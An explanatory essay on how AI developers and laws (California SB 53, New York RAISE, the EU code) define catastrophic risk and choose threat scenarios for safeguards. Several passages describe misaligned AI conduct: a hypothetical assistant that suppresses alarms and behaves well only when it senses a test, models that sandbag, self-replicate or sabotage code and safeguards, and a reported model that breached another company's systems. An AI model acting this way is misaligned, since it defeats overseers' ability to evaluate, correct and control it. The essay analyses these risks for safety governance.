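# Choosing threat scenarios when designing safeguards against catastrophic AI risks

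## Threat scenarios, safeguards and the link between them

A threat scenario is a specific account of how an AI system could contribute to a serious harm, including who or what causes the harm, the steps involved, the AI's contribution and the result. For example, a novice might make a known chemical weapon with a chatbot's advice, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's data centre. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, develop such scenarios before release and design safeguards around them. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from an AI system, through the model's training, filters around the model, rules on who may use it or the security of the computers that store it. Companies cannot prepare for every conceivable harm, so their choice of scenarios largely determines what the safeguards block, whom they stop and how they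 are tested.

### The elements of a scenario

In a hypothetical example, an AI system helps run a water utility. It reads the plant's sensors, answers staff questions in plain language and controls the pumps that add chlorine. A criminal gang that is skilled at breaking into networks but ignorant of water treatment steals an employee's login. The gang gets the assistant to explain which settings matter, raise the dose and silence the alarm. It then demands a ransom while thousands of customers fall ill. This example has the elements of a usable scenario: an actor (the gang), an intent (extortion, as opposed to an accident), an AI capability (knowledge of the plant combined with control of the pumps), a sequence of steps, a target (the utility and its customers) and a size of harm.

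Each element can be described in more detail. "A gang" might mean two teenagers or a professional outfit. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes actors by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The gang here is technically sophisticated but has no prior knowledge of the subject, which the assistant supplies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, defines one kind of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, a budget of up to a million euros and its own attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the organisation it attacks. Security specialists set out the steps in a "kill chain", the sequence that an attacker has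 to complete. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that AI companies do the same and revise the chain regularly as attackers change their methods. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Some researchers define scenarios with fewer elements. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build scenarios for AI-assisted cyberattacks from actor, target and vector (the type of attack). The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), explains that intent and the strength of the defences need no separate entries, because intent follows from the actor and the vector, and the strength of the defences follows from the target. The three elements still yield 560 combinations in cybersecurity alone,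 so somebody has to choose among them. Inferring intent from the actor and the vector suits crime but fails where nobody intends harm, because there is then no attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly objects that the term "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, when some AI risks have no clear one.

A scenario is narrower than a hazard, a risk category or a threat model, though people confuse it with all three. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and it exists whether or not any harm occurs. At the utility, the hazard is the assistant's power over the chlorine pumps, which is also what makes the assistant useful. A risk category is a broad heading. The European Commission's chapter requires its signatories to examine four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control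 over AI; and harmful manipulation. A threat model is a family of related scenarios that a developer assesses together, such as "criminals who hijack the assistant to extort the utility". Usage of this last term varies, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes threat models as the specific ways in which models might pose threats, which is closer to a scenario, and the Commission's chapter uses "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" already has its own meaning in cybersecurity.

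Published threat scenarios can contain very little detail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, reproduces several of Meta's. One is a single sentence about small groups of low or moderate skill gaining the abilities they need for complex chemical and biological work. It includes an actor and a capability, and the heading above it gives an outcome, but there is no target or sequence of steps. A company may have good reason not to publish the steps of a biological attack, but without them outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguard is applied at the right step.

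### From scenario to residual risk

To turn a scenario into a working safeguard, a developer usually starts by setting a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In the gang scenario, the utility's supplier might set it at the point where a person with no engineering knowledge can use the assistant to change the dose across the whole plant. The supplier then evaluates the system on a simulated plant to see whether it has reached the threshold. A fair evaluation also depends on the scenario. The European Commission's chapter asks developers to draw out the model's abilities as skilfully as the scenario's misuse actors would, and to let testers use the version with the fewest safety measures so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability.

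If the system crosses the threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs in a forbidden subject area. Access rules determine who may use which abilities. Anthropic, for instance, exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Monitoring use after release for signs of abuse lets staff step in. Securing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, keeps thieves from running a copy without the other safeguards. Staged release gives a new model to a small group of vetted users first. Developers tend to combine these measures in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach that Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* compares to stacked slices of Swiss cheese.

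Refusal training is a weak choice against the gang, since honest operators also ask the assistant to raise the chlorine dose. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would do more, as would requiring the control room to approve any large change. The supplier then has to test these measures, and the obvious way is to hire people whose skills, time and money roughly match the gang's and have them try to get around the measures.

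Residual risk is what remains once the safeguards count. Murray and colleagues express the risk of a misuse scenario as a product:

yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is in turn the product of the probabilities of passing each step, given success at the earlier ones. In an invented example, two gangs a year each try once. The theft of a login succeeds 20% of the time, the assistant then accepts the command 50% of the time, and the alarm fails to go off 10% of the time. Each attempt therefore has a 1% chance of success. If a success costs £30 million, the expected harm is £600,000 a year. An approval rule that cuts the chance of the assistant accepting the command from 50% to 5% reduces the expected harm to £60,000 a year. In real applications, Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges and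 combine them by simulation. They estimate the risk first without AI and then with it to find the uplift, which is how much more likely or able a person is to cause harm with an AI system than without it.

The supplier must now decide whether it can accept the £60,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) treats this decision as separate from the capability threshold. A dangerous capability is a reason to examine the model more closely and add safeguards, but permission to release it depends on how well those safeguards work. The European Commission's chapter adds a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or attackers later defeat the safeguards. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the process, starting with identifying the risks.

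Murray and colleagues object that the thresholds in current company policies measure only what a model can do, which is the source of a risk but not its size. Such thresholds leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm comes about. The objection seems right, but ability is also the only one of these factors that a developer can measure in its own laboratory before anything has gone wrong. Because data on real incidents are scarce, Murray and colleagues also rely on ability tests, and they use expert opinion to connect the scores to harm. Both approaches need a threat scenario to explain how a model's abilities could lead to people getting hurt.

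Omitting a scenario at the start therefore affects much of what follows. The £60,000 covers one kind of attacker and one method, while the utility's true residual risk includes scenarios that nobody wrote down. Under the European Commission's chapter, an omission can even reduce testing. A developer may skip independent outside evaluation of a new model if it counts as at least as safe as an earlier one, which requires, among other things, that the developer foresees no materially different scenario.

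### The same utility with a different scenario

The same assistant could make the plant's customers sick without a gang being involved. A tired operator on the night shift means to type 2.0 but types 20, and the assistant follows the instruction. Identity checks don't help because the login is genuine, and a classifier that looks for malicious requests finds nothing malicious. A screen that shows the new dose beside the usual one would help, as would a pause until a colleague confirms the change. To test these safeguards, the supplier needs ordinary operators working simulated night shifts, rather than professional attackers, and a count of how many slips get through.

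In another version, nobody types anything. A sensor drifts, the model misreads the drift as a shortage of chlorine, and it raises the dose. An independent second sensor might have prevented this, together with a rule that hands control back to people when the two readings disagree. Better staff training would not have prevented it. Testing the safeguard requires a long series of simulated faults, including odd combinations that the plant has never seen. Capability thresholds are based on the assumption that danger grows with ability, so they are of little use here, where the danger comes from the model's lack of ability.

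The direction reverses again if the model has learned the wrong goal. Suppose training rewarded the assistant for quiet shifts, and it learned to suppress alarms. A more capable assistant would suppress them more skilfully, and it might behave well whenever it recognised a simulation. The supplier would then need to restrict the model's access to the alarms and use tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work. The European Commission's chapter accordingly tells developers to minimise the chance that a model deceives its evaluators.

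Chin draws the same distinctions in general terms. He matches deliberate misuse with customer checks and stronger security, and accidents with accountability and analysis of what failed. He also separates harms that a model causes by succeeding at something from harms that it causes by failing. Some safeguards, though, cover several scenarios. A mechanical limiter on the chlorine pump that no software can override would cap the dose whether a criminal, a typing error or a bad sensor had raised it. But it would not help if the gang switched the pumps off and let untreated water through.

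### Where developers publish their choices

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model becomes capable of causing them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. All twelve policies describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine set capability thresholds. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document showing how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

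A company may list a safeguard beside a threshold in such a policy without committing to it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' newer frameworks are more comprehensive but sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

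The frameworks also cover different dangers. In METR's comparison, Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's includes those and adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models. Companies that build broadly similar technology are thus preparing for different catastrophes, which raises the question of how they choose their scenarios and what they leave out. A serious harm that no chosen scenario describes is a coverage gap, with no safeguard or test aimed at it. A developer with limited staff, money and time also has to work out how to protect against several unlike threats at once.

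## How definitions of catastrophe decide which harms are considered

A developer has to decide what counts as a catastrophe before it compares threats, and that definition excludes some scenarios. For example, the chlorine attack on the water utility makes thousands of customers ill, but it probably falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk that three American states now use. The three laws cover a cyberattack only when no human meaningfully supervises it, and in this attack a gang directs the model throughout. To bring the attack within the definition, a state's attorney general would have to argue, for example, that overdosed tap water is a chemical weapon.

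### One definition in three states

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, set the pattern. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". Either must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

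- gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons;
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretence) if a human did it;
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The law makes three exceptions. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same information. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

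The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both repeat this definition and its exceptions. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but its duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in these states and everywhere else.

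The threshold of 50 was a late change. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York's law also used a figure of 100 before the amendment, as Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment also introduced the wording about a single incident. SB 53's findings give no reason for preferring 50 to 100. New York seems to have changed its figure more to make the rules uniform than because it had reassessed how large a catastrophe has to be.

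The definition of catastrophic risk determines which harms the other duties cover. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must describe how it sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors. The developer may prepare for other harms, but the law does not require it to. The yearly independent audit in Illinois has the same limit, because the auditor's mandate is only to check whether the developer complied with those duties.

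The duty to report incidents is somewhat broader than the duty to plan for catastrophic risks. In all three states, a developer must report losing control of a model if one person is injured, even though a foreseeable risk of one injury is not a catastrophic risk. Officials may therefore learn of dangers that nobody had a duty to plan for. California's Department of Technology must review every year which models and companies SB 53 covers, but that review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws, including the definition.

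### An open list in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, systemic risk, and sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes.

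The European Commission's voluntary code turns this definition into a procedure. Developers that sign it must always assess four specified risks, such as cyber offence and loss of control, and must also search for others. They first list risks to the interests named in the Act, drawing on reports of incidents and near misses and on examples such as privacy, economic security, non-human welfare and concentration of power. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk, including whether it could develop faster than the response to it, set off other risks or be hard to reverse. Finally, they decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

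This procedure can cover a scenario that no legislator thought of, which the closed list in the state laws cannot do. Its weakness is that the developer decides which risks to add, and each one means more work before release. The code is also looser about these additional risks, since a developer must define measurable tiers for the four specified risks but may use other criteria for a risk it has identified itself if tiers do not suit.

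Europe's definition also excludes harms that older and weaker models could cause just as easily, however many people are hurt, because these harms are not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would probably exclude the case of the water utility operator who types 20 instead of 2.0, since any assistant that follows instructions could poison the water in the same way.

### How companies define it

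Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic does not adopt a numerical threshold from any statute, and it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The policy covers more kinds of harm than the state laws do because it does not require a single incident or a listed form of conduct, but the harm must be much more severe. Where the policy gives a scale, for novel chemical and biological weapons, it uses a comparison with COVID-19, which killed millions. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's casualty test but might not count under the policy. The lack of a numerical threshold also makes it hard for outsiders to show that Anthropic wrongly left out a scenario.

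OpenAI has two documents with different scopes. One of them, the 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the Californian and European rules and defines systemic risk to include a model's material contribution to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. The state laws also count serious injuries, so an incident that killed ten people and seriously injured sixty would meet the state laws' threshold but not OpenAI's. This may make little practical difference, because OpenAI presents its figure as one example of severe harm and accepts California's definition elsewhere in the document.

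The document's four risk categories match those in the European code, but OpenAI estimates probability and severity for only three. The fourth is harmful manipulation, where OpenAI's approach "remains exploratory" and it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. OpenAI had earlier been more definite in the first version of its other document, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), a beta that set out four levels of risk for persuasion. That version also described its list of categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

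The Preparedness Framework still exists and covers the risks OpenAI considers most serious, which it selects by its own five criteria. OpenAI's 2026 document explains that it and the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds. Those thresholds further limit the laws' scope. The state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25.

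Companies have a legal reason to keep their statutory frameworks separate from their voluntary policies. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own statutory framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A company that added extra scenarios to that framework might be fined for neglecting them, whereas breaking a promise in a separate voluntary policy does not carry that particular penalty. The law may therefore encourage companies to include only the legal minimum in the statutory framework and to put more ambitious commitments in documents that regulators have less power to enforce.

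### An attack that costs $900 million

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent carries out a cyberattack that costs $900 million and injures no one. The state laws require a cost of more than $1 billion, so they exclude a scenario whose cost could never exceed $900 million. Legislators set minimums like this to reserve the duties for disasters and to spare developers from assessing every costly misuse. The laws include a monetary test so that an attack can count even if nobody is hurt.

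The laws define a risk rather than a result, and nobody knows in advance exactly what an attack will cost. A developer might expect a loss of about $900 million but see a one in four chance that it passes $1 billion. That scenario seems to qualify, since a one in four chance of such a loss is surely material. The $1 billion minimum therefore excludes fewer large attacks than it first appears to. It matters more when an attack causes both deaths and financial losses. An attack that costs $900 million and kills 40 people meets neither test, because the laws do not add the two together. California and New York also disregard falls in share value, which can be a large part of what an attack costs a company's owners.

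These laws do not rank harms above the minimum. Fifty-one serious injuries and five million deaths are equally catastrophic under them, so the definition does not help a developer decide which to prepare for first. The European code has no $1 billion threshold, so a large and sophisticated cyberattack can count even if it causes less damage than that. However, two developers can reasonably disagree about whether the same attack is large enough.

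### Ten thousand frauds

The state laws set a minimum of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would therefore not qualify, even though together they cost $2 billion.

There is a good argument for requiring a single incident. Over enough years, any product with hundreds of millions of users will contribute to more than 50 serious injuries, as cars and ladders do. If the laws counted unrelated events together, nearly every popular model might meet the casualty threshold, and the term would no longer distinguish unusual risks from ordinary ones. An incident also gives the developer something definite to report, which California requires within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. But the requirement excludes harm that builds up through many small events, even when the total is larger than that of a single disaster.

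None of the three laws explains how to tell one incident from several. An attorney general could plausibly call the ten thousand frauds a single incident if one agent ran them all over a weekend, but that would be less plausible if ten thousand unconnected criminals had each used the same model. The second case probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because criminals who choose the victims and approve the messages are supervising the model, and fraud is on the list only when nobody supervises it.

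European law nearly reverses this test. A risk must be able to spread at scale to count as systemic, and the code treats a model's reach as a reason for more concern. Ten thousand frauds could well count as a threat to economic security. A developer could still object that the risk is not specific to advanced abilities, because a much weaker model would have written the same messages. The developer would then have to explain why the criminals had not committed as many frauds with the weaker model.

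### A pandemic with several causes

Suppose a small group releases an engineered virus that kills two million people. One member is a trained virologist, a supplier failed to check an order, and a frontier model helped the group fix a step that had kept failing. Under all three state laws, the test is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the deaths. This wording is useful because almost every misuse also has a human cause, and a stricter test would exempt the developer whenever a person made the final decision. It also excludes cases where the model's help was trivial, such as translating a train timetable for a terrorist.

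The laws do not specify how much help is material. If the group had a 2% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it, the model accounts for a third of the risk, which seems enough. An increase from 2% to 2.05% is much less clearly material, although a pandemic on this scale would make even that increase worth preventing. A developer can roughly estimate this uplift before release, but after a pandemic nobody could tell whether the group would have succeeded on its own. New York's law also expressly leaves large developers free to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

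Besides meeting the causation requirement, the help must be "expert-level", which could exclude patient, ordinary laboratory advice that was decisive for a novice. It must also concern a weapon, which would exclude a virus that leaked from a legitimate laboratory, even if a model had designed it. Under the European Commission's code, which covers accidents as well as attacks, the question is whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they could do. This fits the novice's case better because it concerns the change in what a person can do rather than the level of the advice.

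### A slow loss of public oversight

Legislators listed specific conduct so that developers know which abilities to test and AI law does not cover every accident involving a computer. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 concentrates on catastrophes and leaves aside more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The list also excludes some physical disasters. One example is the water utility case in which a drifting sensor leads the model to raise the dose without supervision, because a human who made the same honest mistake would not ordinarily be guilty of murder or assault. Of all the scenarios at the plant, the assistant that learned to suppress alarms fits the list best, because it arguably evades its user's control.

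The definition's list of harms does not cover a gradual loss of public oversight. Over fifteen years, a government might hand tax audits, benefit decisions and the drafting of rules to AI systems, until no official could check the results or do the work without them. People would have given up control gradually, through successive budgets, so the systems would not have evaded it. No single incident would mark the loss, and there might be no deaths or property damage. For the federal government, the exception for its lawful activity might also apply.

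The other definitions could more easily include such a loss. "Fundamental destabilization of global systems" could describe it if it spread across many countries, although Anthropic does not name it among the policy's capability thresholds. The examples that developers must draw on under the European code include democratic processes and concentration of power, so a developer could put the scenario on its list. It would then have to show that the danger comes specifically from the most advanced abilities, even though much of it comes from officials' willingness to rely on whatever system they have. A developer that preferred not to assess the scenario could cite that willingness as a reason to leave it out.

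## Criteria for choosing which threats to prioritise

Developers use criteria beyond their definition of catastrophe to decide which threats get thresholds, tests and dedicated safeguards, because the definition does not rank the threats it covers. OpenAI gives these only to risks that meet every item on a checklist. Anthropic weighs several considerations together, so a threat that does poorly on one can still become a priority. The two companies therefore sometimes treat the same threat differently.

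### OpenAI's checklist

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, lists "Tracked Categories", the AI capabilities that the company follows most closely. A capability belongs on the list if it creates a risk that is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm;
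- severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure could stop it once the outcome has occurred.

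Three areas passed in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the use of AI to speed up AI research.

The severity criterion is much stricter than the state laws' threshold of 50 casualties. The chlorine attack on the water utility would meet it only if thousands of customers died or were gravely injured, not if they were ill for a week. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

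Whether a risk is net new depends heavily on its description, because OpenAI takes into account the scale of the outcome, its cost and who causes it. Governments made nerve agents long before AI existed, but a nerve agent made by a novice would be new. Similarly, fraud is old, but ten thousand tailored frauds run by one person for a few hundred dollars might count as new. The criterion therefore excludes little until someone has settled on a description. The 2021 baseline matters more, because it stops a developer from treating last year's chatbots as existing tools and concluding that each new model adds only slightly to the danger. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep".

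The last criterion covers harms that happen at once, such as deaths from a nerve agent, and slower harms that nobody could repair. Self-improvement might take months, but OpenAI calls it potentially irremediable because a rapid acceleration in AI research would be hard to track and could outpace the company's oversight. A slow harm that people could reverse doesn't meet the criterion, however large it becomes.

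A risk must meet all five criteria to be listed, which makes wrongful exclusion more likely than it may appear. If assessors judge each criterion correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a risk that truly meets all five will pass only 59% of the time (0.9^5), while a risk that truly fails exactly one will pass about 7% of the time. A checklist of this kind is much better at excluding unsuitable risks than at admitting suitable ones. This balance is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, for which a missing safeguard usually does more harm than an unnecessary one. OpenAI reviews the list periodically, so it can correct a wrongful exclusion if it notices one in time.

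OpenAI also has a second list, "Research Categories", for risks that concern it but do not meet its criteria for tracking. These include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, copy itself and survive on its own, deliberately underperform in tests, and undermine its safeguards. OpenAI measures tracked capabilities at every major release and requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, whereas for the research categories it promises mainly to develop threat models and better tests. Persuasion is on neither list because OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle it through other policies.

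OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework. By August 2026, one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach. Most of the existing document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level. The planned changes mostly concern safeguards during training, so the five criteria may well remain.

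### Anthropic's weighing

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a looser method. The company looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and where AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and background conditions. It checks each scenario against history and considers whether work on one threat would help with others. It also considers how hard it would be to notice the danger early, because the case for preventing a threat instead of waiting to respond is stronger when there is less warning.

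In February, Anthropic had four priority threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks were not a separate priority, although the company studies them elsewhere. Its August 2026 report lists three priority threats, with known and novel chemical and biological weapons under one heading.

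The case for including sabotage illustrates this weighing. A model that writes much of the code at an AI company or a government agency might tamper with research, plant security flaws or manipulate decisions. Such tampering may hurt nobody directly, so Anthropic ranks it by how much it would raise the likelihood of other catastrophes. If the threat of sabotage raised that likelihood by half, after allowing for the chance that no sabotage happens, it would add about half the expected harm of those catastrophes. Anthropic considers the threat at least plausible once models can do roughly what its own research scientists do, because staff would then routinely let them do major technical work with little supervision. Anthropic also expects early work on sabotage to prepare it for other risks.

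OpenAI puts much of the same behaviour, such as a model hiding vulnerabilities in the code of its own safeguards, in a research category. The companies could classify it differently even if they agreed about how dangerous it is, because OpenAI keeps a risk off its main list if the threat model is immature or there is no good test, while Anthropic can weigh those weaknesses against the possible damage.

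Anthropic and OpenAI also use historical evidence differently. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. OpenAI looks for outcomes that were previously out of reach, so a lack of precedents tends to favour including a risk. Under Anthropic's approach, history alone would lower the priority of biological terrorism, because terrorists have seldom used biological weapons and have never killed large numbers of people with them. It remains a high priority because AI might supply the expertise that earlier groups lacked. However, a developer could make a similar exception for almost any threat it already wanted to include.

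Weighing factors also makes decisions harder for outsiders to challenge. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and otherwise reasons informally, and it publishes no weights, so someone who thinks it wrongly left out a threat cannot point to the step where the reasoning failed. With OpenAI's checklist, a critic can at least ask which of the five criteria the threat does not meet.

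### Where the candidates come from

Analysts need to identify possible threats before they can prioritise them. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to identify them. Analysts can start with a catastrophic outcome, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might make it possible. Or they can start with what models can do and work out how those abilities might cause harm. They then narrow down the candidates through forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, crisis simulations and studies of earlier technologies.

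Meta took the first route in its 2025 framework. It began with outcomes it wanted to prevent, worked backwards to scenarios that could produce them, and then identified the abilities a model would need. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria. Starting from outcomes keeps attention on actual harm, so a high score on a biology test matters only if it makes some disaster more likely. But people can start only from disasters they can name. At the water utility, an analyst who began with mass poisoning would soon think of the criminal gang, but would be less likely to think of the assistant that learned to suppress alarms. Someone who began with the assistant's control over the alarms might quickly find the scenario in which it suppresses them, along with hundreds of harmless ones. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches, which seems right.

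The Forum suggests four features for deciding which threats belong in a frontier safety framework. The model should add to the risk compared with existing tools, and the harm should be severe and large in scale, have a credible path to occurring, and be sudden or potentially irreversible. These features closely match four of OpenAI's criteria. The Forum says more explicitly that a credible risk can be unlikely, and its example of large-scale economic damage is tens of billions of dollars, a tenth of OpenAI's figure. It does not require the risk to be measurable.

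The Forum also observes that governments in many countries already recognise these dangers, whereas culture may shape how people perceive other AI risks. This agreement makes common standards easier to write. But it is weak evidence of how dangerous a threat is, and governments will not have had time to agree about a new threat.

Google DeepMind sorts risks by severity. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company reserves its strictest oversight for "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In September 2025 it added such a level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. In April 2026 it introduced a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", to catch less extreme risks sooner in some areas. (OpenAI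 uses "tracked" for its top-priority risks.) A lower tier makes a mistake in choosing risks less serious, because a risk that misses the top tier can still have a threshold and a test. OpenAI's research categories, by contrast, hold risks that the company does not yet understand well enough, some of which could be as severe as anything on its main list.

### The argument for a short list

Anthropic defends its short list by arguing that concentrating on a few risks produces more robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin". The argument relies on four premises: effort is limited, a few threats account for most of the expected damage, safeguards against those threats partly protect against others, and the remaining threats will give enough warning for a later response.

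There is good evidence that safety effort is limited. An automated supervisor at Anthropic flags around 10,000 possible problems a week in the work of the company's coding agent. Other models filter and summarise the flags, and a researcher reviews the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Computing power is scarce too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The scarcity is partly the companies' own doing, since they spend billions on training and choose their own safety budgets, but money does not quickly produce people who understand both virology and language models. Effort is therefore limited in any given year. That does not establish how short the list of priority threats should be, and a company whose revenue doubles ought to be able to lengthen it.

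Nobody can estimate the damage well, which is a different problem for the claim that damage is very unequal. Anthropic calls novel weapons an "inherently uncertain" threat, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that most numerical estimates rest on expert opinion. A ranking can still be correct despite large errors if the gaps between threats are larger. If two threats seem equally likely and one could kill a million people while the other could kill a hundred, the first ranks far higher even if it is actually a hundred times less likely than estimated. This defence works for comparing a pandemic with a local accident, but it is much weaker near the cut-off, where two threats of similar size may be treated completely differently because only one made the list.

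Safeguards designed for one threat can also help against others, though to varying degrees. Anthropic designed its security monitoring mainly to catch outside hackers and malicious employees, and thinks it may also limit a misaligned model. It hopes that classifiers built for known chemical and biological weapons could help with novel ones. But its automated screening for bioweapons misuse does not target sabotage. Access controls seem to transfer better than filters for a particular subject, because they block anyone without authorisation. Even a company that builds the most general safeguards needs threat scenarios to decide how strong to make them, since a safeguard that stops an amateur may not stop a professional gang.

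The premise about warnings is the weakest of the four, because warning signs help only if someone is looking for them. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff are less likely to investigate rare model failures with "no clear path to catastrophe". An early sign of an unlisted threat might look like one of these failures, since no one has yet worked out how the threat could lead to catastrophe. The best reply is that a company can monitor for many more threats than it builds safeguards against. Anthropic studies misuse in cyberattacks, effects on jobs and models that flatter their users, all of which are outside its priority threats. The Frontier Model Forum recommends examining how people use models after release for the same reason.

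OpenAI had aimed its monitoring mainly at the internal uses and training runs that it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. After the Hugging Face incident, it extended monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for models at or above the level of one called Sol. The incident gave OpenAI a warning before it released the model, and it slowed its work in response. But it learned that its monitoring was too narrow only after somebody else's systems had been breached.

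### What measurability does to the list

The most distinctive part of OpenAI's checklist is its requirement that a risk be measurable, and the case for it is strong. A promise to add safeguards "when the model becomes dangerous" means little if no one can tell when that happens. With a test, the company can set in advance a score that indicates the model may have become dangerous, and its managers, its board or an outside assessor can later check whether the model reached it. Tests also make it harder for a company under commercial pressure to decide that a risky model is acceptable.

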